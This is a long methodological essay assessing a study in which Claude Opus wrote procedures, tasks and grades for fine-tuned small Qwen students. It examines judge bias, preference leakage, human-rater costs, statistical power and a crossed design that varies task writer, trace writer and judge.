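However, the small models made many more errors, getting only 66% of the pairs right, where guessing gives 50%. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than those open models, so it probably falls between them and the frontier judges.

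Whichever model Strozzi picks should grade without seeing the earlier verdicts. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading remark that most people had chosen a certain option. Kimi K2.5 answered 87.5% correctly on its own, but only 40.0% when it gave the final answer after reading the reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in the same role, so reviewing another judge's reasoning can work, but a model's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its accuracy as a reviewer.

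Three verdicts on each of 200 answers are still evidence about only 200 answers, so the analysis should not treat them as 600 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues compared tests that treated every vote as a separate observation with tests that counted each item once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the test that treated votes as separate found a significant difference.

### What people contribute

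Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, a φ of about 0.08 to 0.16. That is much better than the models' figure, but the method favours people in two ways. Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item, which removes any habit that one person carries from item to item. The human majority also defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct. The estimate also measures how closely people's errors follow each other's, while Strozzi needs to know how closely they follow Opus's.

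The stronger reason to use people is that they provide a reference outside the group of models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues could measure how far two judges' preferences differed, but not how much each judge contributed to the difference, so they had three trained annotators compare student models' answers to 100 questions. Compared with the annotators' verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

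Human labels also show which remedies work. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged and that included answers from students of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Using the human verdicts to decide what counted as an error, they measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of the related model than against it:

| Remedy | Bias in GPT-4's errors |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
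| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts | 7.3 |

The last method, contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias on a held-out set of similar comparisons and adjusts new verdicts to correct for it. It removed more than half of the bias, while three of the other four remedies made the bias slightly worse. Without the human labels, all five might have looked equally sensible. The paper describes the pairs inconsistently, though. Its appendix says they compare GPT-4's own answers with a student model's. If that is right, the figures partly measure ordinary self-preference.

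Human scores can also show that a judge's scale is too fine. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that its grades separated only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

Calibrating a judge to human verdicts makes it more like the raters, including in their biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove a judge's preference for longer summaries. The human scores correlated with length at 0.79, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the summaries people rated highest. If Strozzi's raters were also impressed by Opus's numbered steps, calibrating to their verdicts would preserve that preference.

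### How far a few human labels go

People don't have to grade everything. The usual method has a model judge all the answers and people grade a random sample of them:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

If Opus passes 92% of all answers, and people pass three fewer than Opus in a sample of 100, the estimate is 89%.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how much human labour this method can save. When the judge grades far more answers than people do, the best version of the method makes each human label worth as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. At a ρ of 0.71, each human label is worth about two. Their main theorem is that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't do better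 than this doubling, so it can replace at most half of the human labels.

Opus is far stronger than the untrained Qwen students, so this ceiling may not apply to Strozzi. If ρ were 0.9, each label would count for about five. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the number of labels needed rarely fell by more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

The same paper explains why a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee accurate pass rates. A judge that is right on a share *r* of the answers can report a pass rate that is off by as much as 1 − *r*, because its errors may all be in the same direction. A Δ-lift combines four pass rates, so a judge that is right 99% of the time could in the worst case shift a lift by four percentage points, which is the 2B student's entire lift.

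*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If both are the same in every condition, then:

reported Δ = (*t* − *f*) × true Δ

With *t* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.20, the reported effect and lift are each 78% of their true values. A judge that errs evenly therefore makes a real lift look smaller.

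Uneven grading errors can inflate the lift. Suppose Opus passes 20% of wrong answers in general but 50% of those that a trained student writes with a procedure in its prompt. If 10% of the student's answers with the procedure are wrong, the higher pass rate adds 0.30 × 0.10, or three percentage points, to the lift. A single correction for the whole study would miss this, so human raters need to grade enough answers in each condition to measure Opus's error rates separately.

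### What 200 episodes can measure

Strozzi doesn't specify how he would divide the 200 episodes. Suppose they all come from one student at one stage of training, with 100 answers in each condition. An answer scores +1 if the human passes it and Opus fails it, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if they agree. The shift in Δ is the average score with the procedure minus the average without it.

Assume that the tasks are a random sample, that the disagreements are independent, and that they go in both directions about equally often. If the human and Opus disagree on a share *q* of the answers, each score has a variance of about *q*, and:

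standard error of the shift in Δ = √(*q*/100 + *q*/100)

A shift in the lift requires answers from before and after training, which leaves 50 in each of four groups and doubles the standard error. These are the 95% margins in percentage points:

| Share of answers on which human and Opus disagree | Margin for a shift in Δ | Margin for a shift in the Δ-lift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±3.9 | ±7.8 |
| 5% | ±6.2 | ±12.4 |
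| 6.75%, as for GPT-5.4 on the untrained 4B student | ±7.2 | ±14.4 |
| 10% | ±8.8 | ±17.5 |

Strozzi's lifts are 4 to 7.5 points. Even if people and Opus disagreed on only 2% of the answers, the margin of error for a lift would be more than 7.5 points. Dividing the 200 episodes among all three students would make the margins even wider.

The table treats the tasks as a sample from an endless supply. If we only want to know how people would judge the existing 200 tasks, the margins are smaller because the sample covers a large share of them. At 5% disagreement, they shrink to about ±4.4 for Δ and ±10.8 for the lift. A sample of this size could expose a gross failure, such as Opus passing every answer with numbered steps, but it couldn't confirm a lift of four points.

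Scarinci and colleagues used their experts more efficiently. An expert reviewed all 1,416 listings where the panel's verdict differed from the generator's label, plus a sample of 400 from the 11,310 where the two matched. The expert overturned 12 of those 400, and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed.

Strozzi could do the same with the untrained 4B student. His raters would grade all 27 answers on which Opus and GPT-5.4 disagree and use the other 173 gradings on a random sample of the 373 on which the models agree. If the models share ten errors, as in the middle row of the earlier table, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one of them. The margin for a shift in Δ on the existing tasks would fall from about ±4.8 points to ±3.3.

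People could instead grade all 800 answers behind one student's lift. At Strozzi's price that would cost $200 to $400, and the only uncertainty left about this lift on these tasks would come from the raters' mistakes.

### The limits of human raters

A budget of $50 to $100 for 200 answers is low. If reading and grading each answer takes three minutes, the sample takes ten hours, so the budget pays $5 to $10 an hour. A logic expert at $50 an hour would cost $500 for the same sample and $2,000 for all 800 answers. Expertise matters because many of Strozzi's tasks depend on distinctions that an untrained reader may not know, such as the difference between an invalid argument and a valid one with a false premise.

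People also disagree with one another. The three annotators in *Preference Leakage* agreed 78.6% of the time on average, although choosing the better of two answers is more subjective than deciding whether one is correct. In the 2023 study that made it acceptable to use models as judges, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Agreement was much higher in *SynthAVE*, where two experts gave the same label to 395 of 400 listings. They came from different teams, but both were researchers on the project and knew its categories well. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. One expert overturned 12 of the panel's labels and the other overturned five, so they should have differed on at least seven listings, not five.

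Every mistake a rater makes looks like a disagreement with Opus and widens the margins in the table. Taking a majority vote of three raters per answer triples the cost but reduces these mistakes. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Expert judgments are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, treats human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. Model judges have a milder version of this problem because developers retire old models.

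A crowd worker who earns 25 cents for grading a long answer has a good reason to paste it into a chatbot, and the "human" verdict then comes from a model, quite possibly Claude or GPT. If a third of the verdicts came from models that share Opus's mistakes, the raters would find only about two-thirds of those mistakes, and the study would report a reassuring level of human agreement. Supervised sessions or raters known to the researcher reduce this risk but cost more. Dorner and colleagues' theory also covers crowd workers because they, like model judges, can be imperfect substitutes for experts.

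### What to ask besides "is this answer right?"

Human raters who only mark answers do the same job as GPT-5.4. They could use the same hours better by examining the material Opus wrote.

In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) had human annotators check stored answers for a test on engineering diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had created these answers by copying parts tables from scanned military manuals. The annotators compared 50 of its tables with the original pages and found 819 of 830 entries correct. The team also checked that the diagram and its table contained enough information to answer each question in a separate set of 60 written by a human expert.

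Strozzi's tasks have no original page to check against, so reviewers would have to work through each task themselves. The order matters, because a plausible stored answer can talk a reader into accepting it:

1. Solve the task before seeing the stored answer or the procedure.
2. Look at the stored answer. Is it correct, and could a careful person defend a different one?
3. Does the task require the skill it is supposed to test, or would common sense be enough?
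4. Read the procedure. Does one of its steps point straight to a clue planted in the task?
5. Could this passage plausibly occur outside a test?

Question 2 would catch wrong stored answers, questions 3 and 4 are about how well Opus's tasks fit its procedures, and question 5 would show whether the test is mostly tidy cases. At five minutes per task, reviewing all 200 would take about 17 hours and cost roughly $500 at $30 an hour.

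Strozzi has already published the verdicts, so he could drop the tasks that reviewers reject and recalculate the lifts without training or testing anything again. The 4B student's lift of 7.5 points is a net gain of 15 tasks out of 200. If reviewers rejected 20 tasks at random, they would remove one or two of those 15 and the lift would barely change. If the 20 included nine of the 15, the lift would fall to 6/180, or 3.3 points. The reviewers shouldn't know which tasks contributed to the lift, since that could influence what they reject.

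Reviewers can reject a bad task, but they can't judge kinds of tasks that Opus never wrote. A different author would have to write those tasks to test how the students do on them.

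## Changing who writes the corpus

An experiment can measure corpus-stage bias by changing the author of the test, the author of the traces and the judge separately.

### The crossed experiment

Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each receive Strozzi's 40 skill descriptions. Each writes its own procedures, 400 training tasks and a set of test tasks, with the same mix of question types. Each then solves its training tasks to produce traces. One copy of Qwen3.5 4B trains on Opus's traces and another on GPT's. Both copies and the untrained model answer both test sets, with and without each set's procedures. Opus and GPT then judge all the answers.

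Two trace writers, two task writers and two judges give eight Δ-lifts. Strozzi has already measured two of them:

| Traces by | Test tasks by | Judge | 4B student's lift | What the cell helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | Opus | +0.075 | Starting point, with one model in every job |
| Opus | Opus | GPT | +0.105 | Judging-stage bias: same answers, different judge |
| Opus | GPT | Opus | Unknown | Dependence on the task writer: same student, different test |
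| Opus | GPT | GPT | Unknown | Whether that dependence survives a change of judge |
| GPT | Opus | Opus | Unknown | Dependence on the trace writer: same test, different student |
| GPT | Opus | GPT | Unknown | Preference leakage: whether each judge favours its own student |
| GPT | GPT | Opus | Unknown | Home advantage: whether GPT's student also does better on GPT's tasks |
| GPT | GPT | GPT | Unknown | Whether the home advantage survives a change of judge |

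The central comparison keeps the judge fixed and subtracts the lift of Opus's student on GPT's tasks from its lift on Opus's tasks. If the lift is 0.075 on Opus's tasks and 0.035 on GPT's, then 0.04 of the 0.075 depends on who wrote the test.

The student trained on GPT's traces helps explain why. If its lift is 0.075 on GPT's tasks and 0.035 on Opus's, the reverse of the pattern in Opus's student, then each student has a home advantage, an extra lift on tasks by the model that wrote its traces. If its lift is instead 0.075 on Opus's tasks and 0.035 on GPT's, then Opus's tasks produce a larger lift in any student, perhaps because they are tidier. Strozzi's result would depend on which model wrote the tasks in both cases, but only in the first would this be because the student trained on text by the same model.

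Write L(O,G) for the lift of Opus's student on GPT's tasks, and so on. The average home advantage is:

½ × {[L(O,O) − L(O,G)] + [L(G,G) − L(G,O)]}

The untrained model's scores cancel out of this calculation. Both students started as the same untrained model, so its scores on Opus's tasks appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as do its scores on GPT's tasks. In Strozzi's study the judges disagreed most about the untrained models, so the cancellation removes the least reliable part of the data.

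Subtraction doesn't remove every difference between the test sets, though. If GPT's tasks contain more faults, those faults may shrink every lift measured on them. Suppose they halve all lifts, and Opus's student is simply better, with a lift of 0.10 on Opus's tasks against 0.05 for GPT's student. On GPT's tasks the lifts would be 0.05 and 0.025, and the formula would report a home advantage of 0.0125 where none exists. Writers do differ in quality. When Zheng and colleagues had six models write tests in several subjects, their checks rejected 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. Tests by writers with more rejected questions also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones, even after the rejected questions were removed.

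The tasks also need to be harder than Strozzi's, because his trained 4B student's near-perfect score leaves almost no room for a home advantage to show.

### Why 200 tasks per writer are too few

Each task contributes +1 to Δ if the student passes only with the procedure, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the result is the same. The variance of this score is the share of tasks where the results differ, minus Δ². In Strozzi's study, the results differed on about 15 of 200 tasks for the trained 4B student and 40 for the trained 2B student, so the variances are:

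4B: 0.075 − 0.065² = 0.071

2B: 0.200 − 0.100² = 0.190

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the standard formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

Here *V*/*n* is the variance of the quantity being estimated. For one student's lift on its own writer's tasks minus its lift on another writer's tasks, *V* is twice the sum of the trained and untrained variances. For the average home advantage, *V* is the trained variance alone, because the untrained scores cancel and the formula averages over two students.

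Strozzi doesn't report the spread for untrained models, so it has to be an assumption. The other assumptions are that tasks are independent, that both writers' tasks produce the same spread, and that the students' results on a task are uncorrelated. For a difference of 4 points, the required number of test tasks per writer is:

| Assumed spread | One student, own tasks minus another's | Average home advantage, two students |
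|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B figure throughout | 1,400 | 350 |
| Trained 4B figure; 2B figure for the untrained model | 2,600 | 350 |
| Trained 2B figure throughout | 3,700 | 930 |

So 200 tasks per writer are too few. With one student and the middle assumption, they would give only about a 12% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. The smallest difference they could reliably detect would be 14 points, nearly twice the largest lift in Strozzi's main results. Training a second student lowers that minimum to between 5 and 9 points. For measuring home advantage, adding a second student helps more than adding hundreds of tasks.

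Treating the tasks as independent probably underestimates the number needed, because tasks on the same skill resemble each other. The 16 tasks that the trained 4B student failed without a procedure covered 11 skills, whereas 16 failures scattered at random would have covered about 14. If scores on tasks for the same skill have a correlation of 0.05, and a skill's effect in one writer's tasks is unrelated to its effect in the other's, the number of tasks needed rises from 350 to about 580. With the 2B spread, no number of tasks on only 40 skills would be enough, so the designers would need more skills. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can estimate power by simulation when two models' results on the same items are correlated.

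More tasks can't remove the variation between training runs either. If a lucky run raises a student's Δ equally on both test sets, the gain cancels out, but if it raises Δ on only one set, the gain looks like a home advantage. Three runs for each trace writer would give a rough estimate of this effect.

### What it would cost

A small version needs about 400 test tasks per writer and one training run for each of the two students. Including the untrained model, that makes 4,800 answers and 9,600 verdicts. At Strozzi's price of 2.5 to 5 cents per verdict, the judging costs $240 to $480. Writing the new tasks and traces might add $70 to $140, assuming 5 to 10 cents each, and computing might add perhaps $50.

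A more convincing version, with 1,000 test tasks per writer and three runs for each trace writer, needs 56,000 verdicts, which would cost $1,400 to $2,800. Other costs might bring the total to between $2,300 and $3,800. That includes about $500 for people to check 100 test tasks from each writer. Ballı's unread corpus shows why they should do this before anyone runs the experiment.

Using models for that check would be cheaper but less reliable. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), human judges didn't support the intended answer for 5.5% of the sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar test, while a panel of models flagged 1.7%. The models almost always agreed with the benchmark's answer.

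### Cheaper tests of one explanation at a time

The cheapest test replaces each procedure with a sham of the same length and layout that contains no useful instructions for the task. For example, the sham might be instructions to read the passage twice, restate it and check its spelling. Every training prompt for Strozzi's students included a procedure, so any numbered block might now trigger the habits they learned. If the trained 4B student gains much less from the sham than from the real procedure, that explanation fails. Running the sham on the trained and untrained 4B models requires 400 new answers, which cost $10 to $20 to judge. The test can't detect a close fit between Opus's procedures and Opus's tasks, because the sham removes that fit along with the useful content.

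Having people write the procedures would test that fit. They would work from the skill descriptions without seeing Opus's tasks or procedures, and the students would answer the same 200 tasks again. If the lift remains, it doesn't depend on one model having written both the instructions and the problems. Forty procedures would cost $1,200, at an hour each and $30 an hour. A smaller lift would be harder to interpret, because the human procedures might be worse. The untrained models' results would give some indication of that, since a badly written procedure should hurt their performance too.

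The control student that Strozzi proposed, trained on 353 ordinary Opus answers, would show whether the lift comes from examples of procedures or from practice in careful reasoning. Strozzi also allows that the control's lift might change differently with model size. The ordinary answers should match the originals in length and end with the same "ANSWER:" line, or the control will also differ in format. Even a clear result in Strozzi's favour would leave the test tasks unchecked, because both students would take a test written by Opus.

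A small test written by people is the most direct check on the tasks, but also the most expensive for what it can measure. If a task takes 20 minutes to write and check at $30 an hour, 100 tasks cost $1,000. They would show whether the trained 4B student's pass rate falls sharply on problems that Opus didn't write. But the margin of error on the lift would be about ±10 points, so they couldn't show whether the lift is real. Detecting a 7.5-point lift with 80% probability would take about 360 tasks. A lift of that size on a human-written test would show that the result isn't limited to model-written tasks.

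### Human-written and model-written tests of the same skill

Several studies have compared the two kinds of test directly, though none with a fine-tuned student and a Δ-lift. Besides the DROP questions, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate CondaQA, a test of whether models understand negation. Each question comes with four versions of a passage, and the stricter of the two scores counts only questions that a model answers correctly for all four:

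| Model | Ordinary accuracy: human / generated | All four correct: human / generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% / 79.7% | 39.5% / 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 84.1% | 37.2% / 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% / 83.1% | 41.9% / 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% / 81.4% | 51.2% / 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% / 76.3% | 39.5% / 38.6% |

GPT-4o moves from last place in accuracy on the human questions to first on the generated ones. Llama moves from first to last by the stricter score. The three OpenAI models gained about 9 points of accuracy on average and the other two gained 3. This gap might mean that questions written by an OpenAI model favour OpenAI models, although GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote them, gained only 3 points. The samples were also small. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 43 human-written sets and 44 generated ones, so even Llama's 15-point drop could be due to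 chance. The five models ranked in the same order by score on both versions of DROP.

Search engine researchers have studied this question for longer, because a test collection needs many queries and people are slow to write them. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analysed a collection with 51 human queries, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older Google model. Search systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries. When scores were adjusted statistically for query length and difficulty, GPT-4's queries still raised them by 0.059 under human judging, on a scale from 0 to 1.

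Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based search systems, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from scatter plots with only 18 GPT-4 queries. Their regression tests whether GPT-4 *as a judge* favours such systems, but it has no term for the effect of GPT-4's queries. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), an earlier analysis of queries from the same two models, found no clear evidence of favouritism.

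The order of the systems held up better than their scores. According to *STCALIR* (2026), research on biases in generated search collections has found rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.91 by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, this means 86% to 95% of pairs kept their order. That is enough to choose between clearly different search engines, but a stable ranking doesn't show that a measured difference of 4 points is the right size.

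How well synthetic tests agree with human ones also depends on what varies between the systems. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested programs that look up documents and have a language model answer from them. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions. When only the lookup settings differed, the human and synthetic tests mostly agreed on the ranking, with an average τ of 0.84 on the most consistent measure. When the language model answering the questions differed instead, many of the correlations were low and some were negative. Each ranking had only four or five systems, so a single swap changes τ a lot, but the contrast appeared across four datasets.

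The researchers suggest two reasons: different kinds of question and a bias towards some models' style. People asked short or vague questions, while GPT-4o asked specific ones that a single passage could answer. Strozzi's comparison resembles the less reliable case because fine-tuning changes the language model itself.

### Repairing a test by mixing generators

Instead of measuring the bias, a researcher can try to reduce it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues followed their measurements of self-bias with a repair that uses several generators at once. It has four steps:

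1. Each generator proposes topics and other features for the questions, and then merges the best of everyone's proposals into its own list. This is meant to stop a generator from writing only about what it does well.
2. After the generators have written their questions, a randomly chosen generator rewrites each one in its own words.
3. All the generators answer the question. The original writer reads their answers and reasoning, and corrects its stored answer if they persuade it.
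4. A program combines the tests and gives more weight to those that agree with the rest.

The fourth step is circular by design, since the program has no human-made test to compare with. The program first weights all the tests equally and calculates each model's average score. It then correlates each test's scores with those averages, uses the correlations as new weights, and repeats until the weights settle.

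Yuan and colleagues tried the method on mathematics, language understanding and common sense, with two ways of generating questions. The average correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The extra steps increased token use by about 30%.

The results for mathematics show where the improvement came from:

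| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, paraphrasing and corrected answers | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Also mixing the generators' tests equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Also weighting the tests | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Almost three-quarters of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests alone. Much of that is dilution, because each model's questions still favor it but make up a smaller share of the test. If a model has an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions and they make up a third of the test, its advantage on the whole test is about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and equal weights. With seven generators, dilution alone would give 0.014, and they measured 0.008.

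Correcting the answers helped only a little. The share of stored mathematics answers that o3-mini graded as correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. Most of the wrong answers remained after a review by seven models. Enlarging the test from 50 to 200 questions per subtopic didn't help either, since self-bias with equal weights stayed at about 0.021.

For Strozzi, a mixed test would be an easy improvement. If Opus wrote a quarter of the tasks and three other models wrote the rest, a home advantage of 4 points would add only about one point to the lift. The crossed experiment would still show better whether that advantage exists, because a mixed test hides it along with the differences between writers.

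### Habits that different writers share

Both the crossed experiment and the mixed test rely on the generators having different biases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers asked models for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a product description. They compared the responses using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

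Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Human answers to the same requests would show how much of this excess is specific to models, but neither group collected them.

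Schaeffer and colleagues still found a strong shared habit in their own experiment. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. This is close to a worst case, because time was one of the least varied of their 12 subjects. They also found that a different prompt could reliably make responses more varied. A researcher could therefore ask both writers of the corpus for awkward cases, such as a passage with two overlapping fallacies or a sound argument that looks like a bad one.

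If Opus and GPT have the same habit, the crossed experiment can't detect it. Writing L* for the true lift and b for each writer's corpus-stage bias, and assuming perfect grading, the comparison between their tasks gives:

(L* + b(Opus)) − (L* + b(GPT)) = b(Opus) − b(GPT)

The same cancellation limits a second judge. In World B, if both writers produced only tidy tasks, the lift would be 0.075 on both tests and the home advantage would be zero, although the true lift is 0.015. A zero would rule out a bias peculiar to Opus, but it wouldn't show that 0.075 is correct.

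The weighting step in *SILENCER* could make a shared habit worse. If six of seven generators write tidy tasks and the seventh writes realistic ones, its test will probably agree least with the others and get the lowest weight. Yuan and colleagues found that the weights did favour the tests that agreed best with human-made ones, but they could confirm this only because they had human-made tests.

Paraphrasing has a similar weakness. It may remove a familiar style, but it can't add a type of problem that the first writer left out. If GPT rewrites all of Opus's tasks, they take on GPT's wording but keep Opus's topics, traps and stored answers. *SILENCER* chooses a different paraphraser at random for each question so that no single style dominates. Even so, paraphrasing alone reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, and it made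 no difference in common sense.

If the two writers' tasks give different lifts, the experiment can't show which lift is right. Xu and colleagues face the same limit with their rankings. Averaging the two lifts would be reasonable only if one happened to be too high and the other too low.

Human writers also have habits. Gill and colleagues note that crowd workers paid by the piece may reuse one pattern to finish faster, and a logician who invents fallacies for a test may write tidier ones than people commit in arguments. The best reference for Strozzi's claim would be passages that nobody wrote as test material, such as newspaper letters, student essays and records of council meetings. People would only have to choose passages by a fixed rule and agree on the answers. Such a sample would include untidy cases in roughly their natural proportion, and there is no particular reason to expect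 Opus or GPT to reproduce that proportion.
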